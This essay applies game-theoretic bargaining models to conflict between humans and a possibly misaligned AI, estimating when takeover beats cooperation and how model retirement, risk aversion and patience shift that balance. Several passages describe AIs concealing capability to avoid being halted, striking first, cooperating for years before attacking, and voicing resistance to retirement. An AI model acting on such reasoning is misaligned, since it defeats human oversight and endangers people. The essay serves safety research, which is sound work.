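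Patient rivals may also fight when victory is lasting but not permanent. Suppose that in McBride and Skaperdas's model the loser has a fixed chance of recovering in each period, after which the rivalry resumes. δ is then multiplied by the chance that the loser does not recover, just as it is multiplied by the chance of another round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If rivals would fight for a permanent victory at any δ above 1/3, an even chance of recovery raises that threshold to 2/3. If the chance of recovery is 2/3 or more, even perfectly patient rivals keep the peace.

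Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes in the Shadow of the Future*, found that patience makes it more likely that conflict is the only equilibrium between groups competing for a country's land, even when both groups would do better by settling. They acknowledge that if the loser could start another fight, the resources spent guarding against it might cancel out the advantage of winning.

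In a conflict between humans and an AI, this condition could hold only for the AI. An AI that took lasting control could prevent people from retaliating or building a rival AI. People who shut down a dangerous AI would still have to pay for monitoring and security, because copies might survive and another developer might build a similar system a year later. The saving that makes victory attractive in McBride and Skaperdas's model would therefore be larger for the AI.

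The resources rivals spend guarding against each other in peacetime may also be small compared with the damage a conflict would do. Peace between humans and a misaligned AI would require people to test it, watch it and protect their computers against it, while the AI might put effort into protecting itself. If the two sides also traded, and gained more from trade in each period than they spent on these precautions, peace would involve no net loss. The reason to fight that McBride and Skaperdas describe would then disappear, however patient the two sides were.

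The lack of enforceable promises looks like a more serious problem. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain strength as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster still once AIs improve themselves. He cites an argument by Fearon that rational rivals may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, so sudden jumps are the greater danger. Some bargains would also shift power. Agreeing to an off-switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, and letting the AI improve itself would weaken the people negotiating with it.

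AIs might be able to make promises that people can't. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) considers ways for AI systems to commit themselves, including further training, and tools that let others verify a commitment by inspecting a system's workings. If people could check that an AI would still share resources after it grew stronger, they would have less reason to attack early. Current inspection methods are far from reliable enough for this, and the check would have to work on a system with a motive to defeat it.

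Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that any device for enforcing a promise would have to bind an AI that may later be able to outthink the enforcer. The terms of the promise also depend on how strong each side is when they agree to it. He therefore recommends setting up such devices while people can still halt the development of more capable AI.

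### When the patient attacker is human

In the preventive war model, the patient side that attacks is the one losing strength. If AIs are growing more capable, that side is humanity. More patient humans have more reason to act now, because they give more weight to the years in which they would have to accept an AI's terms.

A side can act early without starting a war. In Mohseni's model, people can halt the transition to more capable and independent AI after the first of two periods, which preserves the terms they already have. They halt if they expect worse terms later, even when continuing could have made both sides better off. Both sides would avoid this loss if the AI could make a credible promise or cared enough about human welfare. Halting AI development would probably do far less damage than a war between states, so it is easier to justify, but the AI would also see it as a more likely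 threat.

The AI would therefore have a reason to seem weaker than it is. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and hiding capability is easy enough, every highly capable AI will hide it, including those that share human goals, as long as they value continuing to run. People would then struggle to tell when power was about to shift. Goldstein adds that an AI that expected a preventive attack might strike first.

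Human institutions may be too impatient for the model to apply fully. The political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, whom Tingley quotes, argue that leaders tend to have short time horizons, especially in democracies, and so have less incentive to use force against distant threats. An elected government might leave a growing danger to its successors when a more patient one would act. Goldstein would rather remove the cause of the problem by capping improvements in AI capabilities. If A's chance of winning doesn't rise, the left side of the condition for preventive war is negative, and B never attacks.

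Making the AI less patient would not solve this problem, because the condition depends on the discount factor of the side deciding whether to attack. Reducing the AI's patience could also make a peaceful settlement harder. In Tingley's example, if B has a δ of 0.5, A can prevent a war only by giving up the whole resource in the first period in return for a larger share later. A will do this if its δ is at least 1/6. Below that, A would rather fight immediately, even though it has only a 30 percent chance of winning and could expect 80 percent of the resource in every later period if it kept the peace.

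## When patience favours cooperation and when it favours takeover

Patience favoured peace in Salib and Goldstein's model, where an attack brought a single gain and trade could go on for ever, but it favoured war in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, where the winner collected the prize in every later round. A simple model can produce both results, and it helps identify which facts about an AI and its situation matter most. The model is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

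### One model for both effects

Suppose an AI chooses between two plans. If it cooperates, it receives a benefit c every year, starting now. Each year there is a chance q that the arrangement ends for good, because people shut the AI down, replace it or break their promises. The chance of continuing, 1 − q, multiplies δ, as the chance of another round does in a repeated game. Cooperation is therefore worth

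c/(1 − δ(1−q))

If the AI attempts a takeover, it pays a cost k now. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and control then brings w every year from year T onwards. If the attempt fails, the AI gets nothing more. Takeover is worth

pδᵀw/(1−δ) − k

When cooperation is secure (q = 0), multiplying both values by 1 − δ shows that the AI prefers takeover if

pδᵀw − k(1−δ) > c

As δ approaches 1, δᵀ also approaches 1, so the delay before the AI benefits from control matters less. The term k(1−δ) approaches 0 because the AI weighs a one-off loss against an ever longer stream of benefits. A perfectly patient AI only has to check whether pw is greater than c. Patience removes the up-front loss and the delay as obstacles to takeover, but it can't make takeover attractive if the expected yearly benefit is lower than that of cooperation.

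Suppose control is ten times as good as cooperation (c = 1, w = 10), takes five years to bring its benefits (T = 5), and involves a loss equal to the value of five years of cooperation (k = 5).

| δ per year | Cooperation, q = 0 | Cooperation, q = 0.1 | Takeover, p = 0.3 | Takeover, p = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.6 | −0.1 | −3.7 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 12.7 | −0.3 |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 6.9 | 41.4 | 7.4 |
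| 0.99 | 100.0 | 9.2 | 280.3 | 71.1 |

If cooperation is secure and takeover has a 30 percent chance of success, the AI prefers takeover when δ is above about 0.88, which is an effective horizon of a little over eight years. If the chance of success is 8 percent, it never prefers takeover, because 0.08 × 10 is less than 1.

An 8 percent chance of success can be enough to favour takeover when cooperation is insecure. With q = 0.1, cooperation can't be worth more than c/q, or ten years of benefits, however patient the AI is. The value of lasting control has no such limit, so takeover is worth more when δ is above about 0.95. The AI has the same goals, abilities and chance of success as it does when cooperation is secure, and it becomes dangerous only because people might end the arrangement.

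The same formulas give the lowest chance of success at which the AI would attempt a takeover:

| δ per year | Cooperation secure | 10% yearly chance that it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 61% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 11% | 1.5% |

With secure cooperation, this minimum never falls below c/w, which is 10 percent here, whereas with insecure cooperation it falls towards zero as δ approaches 1.

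### A single prize or lasting control

Patience has the opposite effect if a successful takeover brings a single prize G instead of a yearly benefit. Ignoring cost and delay, the attempt is worth pG, and secure cooperation is better when

δ > 1 − c/(pG)

If a successful takeover is worth 100 years of cooperation and the chance of success is 30 percent, the AI cooperates when its discount factor δ is above about 0.967. Salib and Goldstein model the same situation, and their remedy applies here too, which is to make cooperation last long enough, or benefit the AI enough, to outweigh one large gain.

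Whether a gain is a single prize depends on the AI's goal as well as what it seizes. An AI that wants to publish one secret file gains nothing from keeping control afterwards, while one that wants as many paperclips as possible could keep using stolen computers for decades. Money is a single prize if the AI spends it at once, but not if the AI invests it.

Insecure cooperation can also remove the deterrent here. With q = 0.1, cooperation is worth at most 10, so the AI would gamble on a prize with an expected value of 30 however patient it was.

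### Insecure control and growing benefits

An AI that took control might lose it again, to human resistance, a rival AI or its own mistakes. If it loses control with a yearly chance s, takeover is worth

pδᵀw/(1 − δ(1−s)) − k

Suppose cooperation is secure, takeover has a 30 percent chance of success, and s is 2 percent, so control lasts 50 years on average. The AI then prefers takeover only if it is moderately patient, with δ between about 0.90 and 0.988. Below that range, the cost and delay of takeover outweigh its expected benefit. Above it, the AI cares enough about the very distant future to prefer cooperation, whose benefit never ends.

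If both arrangements are insecure, a perfectly patient AI compares c/q with pw/s − k. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.08, takeover is better only if s is below about 5.3 percent, so control would have to last more than about 19 years on average. People could therefore discourage a takeover by making it easier to reverse, for example by keeping some computers and factories that an AI couldn't reach.

Growth matters for the same reason as security. Suppose the benefits of cooperation grow by 2 percent a year while those of control stay constant. With p = 0.3, q = 0 and secure control, the AI prefers takeover only when δ is between about 0.90 and 0.97. If the benefits of control grow by 2 percent a year instead, even the AI with an 8 percent chance of success attempts a takeover when δ is above about 0.96, although cooperation is secure.

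The benefits of cooperation and of takeover could both plausibly grow over time. Trade might bring both sides new inventions, and an AI in control could reinvest everything it had taken. For a very patient AI, a small difference in growth can outweigh a large difference in the starting benefits. When δ is above about 0.98, a stream of benefits that grows by 2 percent a year has infinite value, and the model becomes a poor guide to what a real agent would do.

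### The January 2026 confrontation model

Saklakov's model, published in January 2026, is a special case of this one. The AI earns the same reward per step whether it cooperates or takes control (w = c), so all it gains from takeover is freedom from shutdown. Takeover always succeeds, takes one step and leaves the AI permanently safe.

If q is the chance of shutdown per step and costs are in steps' worth of reward, the AI fights when the cost of confrontation is below

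k* = δ/(1−δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1−q))

| δ per step | Chance of shutdown per step | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 82.2 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | None |

Every row except the 5 percent one uses Saklakov's own examples. The impatient agent in the last row would not fight even if fighting were free, because it would still give up a step's reward now for a future it barely values. When fighting is free, the AI prefers it if δ is above 1/(1+√q), a simpler form of Saklakov's threshold in which q is the risk of shutdown. The smaller the risk, the more patient the AI has to be for fighting to be worthwhile, so the threshold rises from 0.76 for a 10 percent risk to 0.91 for 1 percent and 0.99 for 0.01 percent.

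Saklakov concludes that a capable, misaligned AI with long-term goals will choose confrontation by default, but this depends heavily on the assumption that takeover is certain to succeed. With δ = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown, cooperation is worth 50.25 and certain control is worth 99 before subtracting losses from fighting. If the attempt can fail, the AI needs a success rate above 51 percent even with no such losses, and above 71 percent with losses of 20. However, assuming that control brings no more per step than cooperation may make takeover look less attractive than it is. If control brought ten times as much, a success rate of about 5 percent would be enough, assuming no losses from fighting.

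The table also shows how a precaution can backfire. When the risk of shutdown rises from 1 to 5 percent per step, the AI will give up 82 instead of 49 to escape it. This happens because the risk in the model is the same however the AI behaves. If people shut down only AIs that misbehave, and can tell which ones do, the threat makes takeover less attractive without making cooperation less attractive. Random or mistaken shutdowns, however, weaken an AI's reasons to behave well.

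In Saklakov's model the AI does best to fight immediately or never, because waiting brings no advantage. Saklakov notes that this would change if the AI became more capable over time. Suppose, in the combined model, that the chance of success is 8 percent now and will be 30 percent in ten years. For an AI with δ = 0.95 and secure cooperation, attacking now is worth 7.4, cooperating for ever is worth 20, and cooperating for ten years and then attacking is worth about 33. An AI with δ = 0.8 would never attack. Both AIs would cooperate for the first ten years, so people could not tell them apart by their behaviour in that time.

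### How soon developers retire their models

The yearly chance that cooperation ends matters a lot, so it would help to estimate it for real systems. Developers regularly withdraw old models to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a similar schedule.

| Model | Version date | Retirement date | Months in between |
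|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 |

If retirement were equally likely every month, an average life of 14 months would mean a yearly q of about 0.59, and 20 months would mean about 0.46. With q = 0.6, cooperation is worth less than two years of benefits even to a perfectly patient AI. At the same q, an AI with a δ of 0.99 that cared only about its own operation would attempt takeover in the combined model even if its chance of success were only 0.7 percent.

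Frequent retirement also leaves less time to prepare a takeover. The model assumes that the AI is safe from shutdown once it makes its attempt. If the AI instead had to stay in its developer's service for all five years, it would have only a 1 percent chance of lasting that long at q = 0.6, which would cut its chance of success from 30 percent to about 0.3 percent. Frequent retirement therefore gives an AI more reason to take over but makes slow plans harder to carry out. It offers little protection if the AI can escape quickly or pass its plans to a later model.

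AI companies also announce retirements in advance. Anthropic gives a date before which it doesn't expect to retire each current model, such as November 9, 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2, and at least 60 days' notice of the actual date. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models. An AI that trusted these policies could treat cooperation as fairly secure at first. Once it knew its retirement date, it would have less to lose each day, like a player approaching the final round of a repeated game.

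How long a model lasts also depends on what counts as retirement. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after its version date, but kept it available to developers. A single copy may work for only minutes. Forethought considers copies that care equally about payments to any copy of the same model, and copies that care only about payments to themselves. For a copy that cares only about its own payments, cooperation may end with the conversation, so Forethought recommends paying every copy.

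An AI model's retirement may be temporary. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promises to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that it acted on some of that model's preferences. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to paying users and gave it a place to publish essays, but did not promise to do the same for other models.

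A promise to preserve a model is worth more to a patient AI than to an impatient one. If a developer restarted the stored model in 20 years, an AI with an annual discount factor (δ) of 0.99 would value a benefit received then at 82 percent of the same benefit today, while an AI with a δ of 0.9 would value it at 12 percent. Even to a patient AI, the promise is worth little unless it expects someone to run the stored model and let it pursue its goals.

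### Retirement when a successor has the same goals

An AI that cares about an outcome in the world does not need to keep operating if its replacement will work for the same outcome. Suppose the yearly chance of replacement is 0.6, but each successor has a 90 percent chance of serving the AI's goals. The yearly chance that work toward those goals ends is then only 0.06. A perfectly patient AI would therefore value cooperation at about 17 years of benefits instead of 1.7.

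Some evidence suggests that this distinction affects what models say. In fictional tests that Anthropic describes in its commitments, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially if the new model didn't share its values. In its retirement interview, Claude Opus 3 said it was at peace with retiring but hoped its "spark" would survive in future models. These statements may come from human writing about death and legacy, and they don't show that either model was weighing long-term benefits.

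In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models were often strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Retirement might therefore give newer models less reason to discount the future. But Starlight suspects that these models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. What a model says about retirement may also differ from what it would do.

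Developers try to remove misaligned goals from each new generation of AI, so a misaligned AI should expect its successor to work against it unless it can influence how that successor is trained. An aligned AI could expect its successor to keep most of its goals. A retirement policy that barely matters to an aligned AI might therefore give a misaligned one a strong reason to act soon.

Turnover could also slow down. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay published on November 30, 2026. Since Anthropic retires old models largely to make room for new ones, a long pause might keep current models in use for longer, though it is too early to tell.

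### Diminishing returns to resources

The benefits c and w measure how much the AI values each arrangement, not how many resources it would get. Suppose successful takeover would bring a million times the resources of cooperation, the AI is perfectly patient, and cooperation is secure. If the AI valued every unit of resources equally, it would attempt takeover at any chance of success better than one in a million. If cooperation already gave it half of the greatest benefit it could get from any amount of resources, w could be at most twice c, and it would need better than even odds.

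Forethought proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns of a particular kind, constant absolute risk aversion. The AI's utility from wealth of x dollars is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx)

Here wealth includes the discounted value of future payments, and a higher α means more risk aversion. Utility can never exceed 1, even if the AI gains the whole universe. Suppose a takeover has a 50 percent chance of success, while the AI gives people a 51 percent chance of keeping a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. It cooperates if

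0.51(1 − e^(−αx)) > 0.5

With α = 0.01, a payment of $394 is enough to secure the promise. An AI that valued every dollar equally would require almost the whole universe.

Patience favours cooperation for such an AI. Forethought notes that at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth $394 today. To be worth the same at an annual δ of 0.99, the wage need only be about 1 cent a day, while at 0.5 it must be about 75 cents. The value of takeover hardly changes with δ, because the universe is worth so much that even a heavily discounted share of it gives nearly the maximum utility. Making this AI impatient would therefore do almost nothing to discourage takeover and would raise the wage needed to secure its cooperation.

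However much it was offered, an AI would accept a deal only if it thought payment was more likely than a successful takeover. An AI that was 99 percent sure of winning would reject any promise it thought less than 99 percent likely to be kept. Forethought accepts that payments probably couldn't restrain extremely powerful AIs. It hopes to make deals with earlier systems that are less sure of winning, and to use their work to align later ones.

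Too much risk aversion can also lead an AI to steal rather than cooperate. In Forethought's example, an AI can cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success. With risk aversion set at α = 0.01, it cooperates. If it were more than about seven times as risk-averse, it would try to steal the $10, because even a small sum would bring it close to its maximum utility.

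### Whether AI systems are risk-averse

Developers can't count on newer models to be risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, a gamble with an expected value of 10. They estimated the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. It was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they classify as risk-neutral. The newer GPT models seemed to calculate the expected value and choose the higher number. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Claude Opus 5.5 even more so, with very high rates of refusal, so greater capability doesn't automatically make models less risk-averse.

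A model that looks risk-neutral over 20 tokens could still be very averse to gambling over the universe. In Forethought's example, an AI with an α of one in a million is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it would look risk-neutral in most tests. Yet about $3.94 million would buy its cooperation in the takeover example. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent, and they tested only even odds.

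Training can make a model more risk-averse. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the formula with α = 0.01. They then trained four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma, to give the same responses without the description that a copy of each model gave with it. The training included no numerical menus of the kind used in the main test. On versions of the test with a different format, such as a decision inside a longer piece of work, the best-trained Qwen models chose the intended option 90 and 95 percent of the time. Models trained directly on the original format did so 46 to 57 percent of the time. With Gemma, however, the directly trained models did as well as or better than the character-trained ones on these versions, and the larger character-trained model was too cautious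 whenever a gamble was close to the threshold.

Training the models to be risk-averse also increased their preference for immediate reward on a separate set of questions, in all four models. The two traits may go together in human writing, where a cautious person often prefers a sure thing now. The models were only answering questions, so the result doesn't establish that they would act less patiently as agents. If they did, developers would have to pay them more for long-term cooperation, which would offset some of the advantage of making them risk-averse.

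### The case for making AIs impatient

The argument for impatience is strongest when control would bring lasting benefits, cooperation is insecure, and the AI's values can't otherwise be relied on. In every example above with an annual benefit from control, a low enough δ makes the AI prefer cooperation. Saklakov also considers a short-sighted AI less worrying, though perhaps ineffective at long tasks.

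That loss need not be severe. An AI with an annual δ of 0.8 gives an outcome a year away 80 percent of the weight of an immediate one, which is patient enough for most projects that people now give to AI agents. It gives an outcome ten years away only 11 percent, so it would be poorly suited to planning a power grid or running a long medical study, unless it acted on its users' level of patience instead of its own.

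The larger problem is that impatience encourages smaller crimes. Suppose the AI in the combined model could also commit a quick theft, with a 90 percent chance of gaining the equivalent of three years of cooperation. Cooperation would end whether or not the theft succeeded. With q = 0, the AI resists the theft only if δ is above 0.63. If takeover has a 30 percent chance of success, the AI behaves well when δ is between about 0.63 and 0.88. It steals when δ is lower and attempts a takeover when δ is higher.

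Insecure cooperation narrows this range from both ends. With q = 0.1, the range runs from about 0.70 to 0.85. If q is above 0.37, even a perfectly patient AI would lose too little by stealing to be deterred, so the range disappears. A developer who made an AI less patient to prevent takeover, and also retired it every year, could end up with an AI that had no selfish reason to be honest.

Greater capability can also close the range. If takeover took one year instead of five and its cost fell from 5 to 1, an AI with secure cooperation and a 30 percent chance of success would attempt it at any δ above 0.5, including levels of patience that were previously safe. Impatience therefore gives people the least protection against the AIs that could take control fastest.

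Developers would also struggle to hit such a target. A short training horizon doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent, and current tests can't reliably measure a model's δ over years. Developers also don't know p, w, T or k well enough to say which values of δ are safe.

Impatience also raises the payment needed for work that people can't judge straight away. Forethought suggests paying an AI for alignment research only once people can evaluate the results. If that takes five years, the $394 payment has to rise to about $633 at a discount rate of 10 percent. By the same calculation, it has to rise to about $1,200 at an annual δ of 0.8 and $12,600 at 0.5. These sums are still affordable, but the same multiples would apply to an AI that was much less risk-averse and wanted millions.

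An agent with little future to protect may also take reckless gambles. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop when their budget runs out and never have to cover losses beyond it. In one example, an AI assistant has a budget of 10 points of user satisfaction. A moderate answer has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 20, while a very detailed answer has a 95 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 5 percent chance of losing 100. The moderate answer is better for the user, with an average gain of 7 points compared with 4.5. But if only one round remains, the assistant can't lose more than its 10 points, so the detailed answer is better for its own total, with an average gain of 9 points compared with 8. When more rounds remain, the agent has a reason to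 avoid running out of budget, which can make it more careful. Jarne Ornia and colleagues varied the time remaining, not δ, but an agent that gave little weight to later rounds would have the same reason to gamble.

Making cooperation more secure can discourage takeover without changing the AI's patience. If δ = 0.99 and a takeover has a 30 percent chance of success, people would have to give the AI a benefit of about 2.8 a year to discourage it from attempting one, assuming the AI could rely on that benefit permanently. If the arrangement had a 10 percent chance of ending each year, they would have to give it about 31 a year, three times what the AI would get each year from being in control.

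Developers can offer this kind of security and still keep the power to shut an AI down. An AI with goals in the outside world cares whether the benefits continue, and they can continue after it stops running. Forethought suggests, among other things, a charitable trust with a legal duty to carry out reasonable requests from AIs. If the trust kept spending a retired AI's earnings on the projects that AI had chosen, developers could replace the AI when they needed to, and q would depend on whether the trust honoured its commitments. This would not satisfy an AI that valued its own continued operation, or one whose projects were too harmful for anyone to fund.
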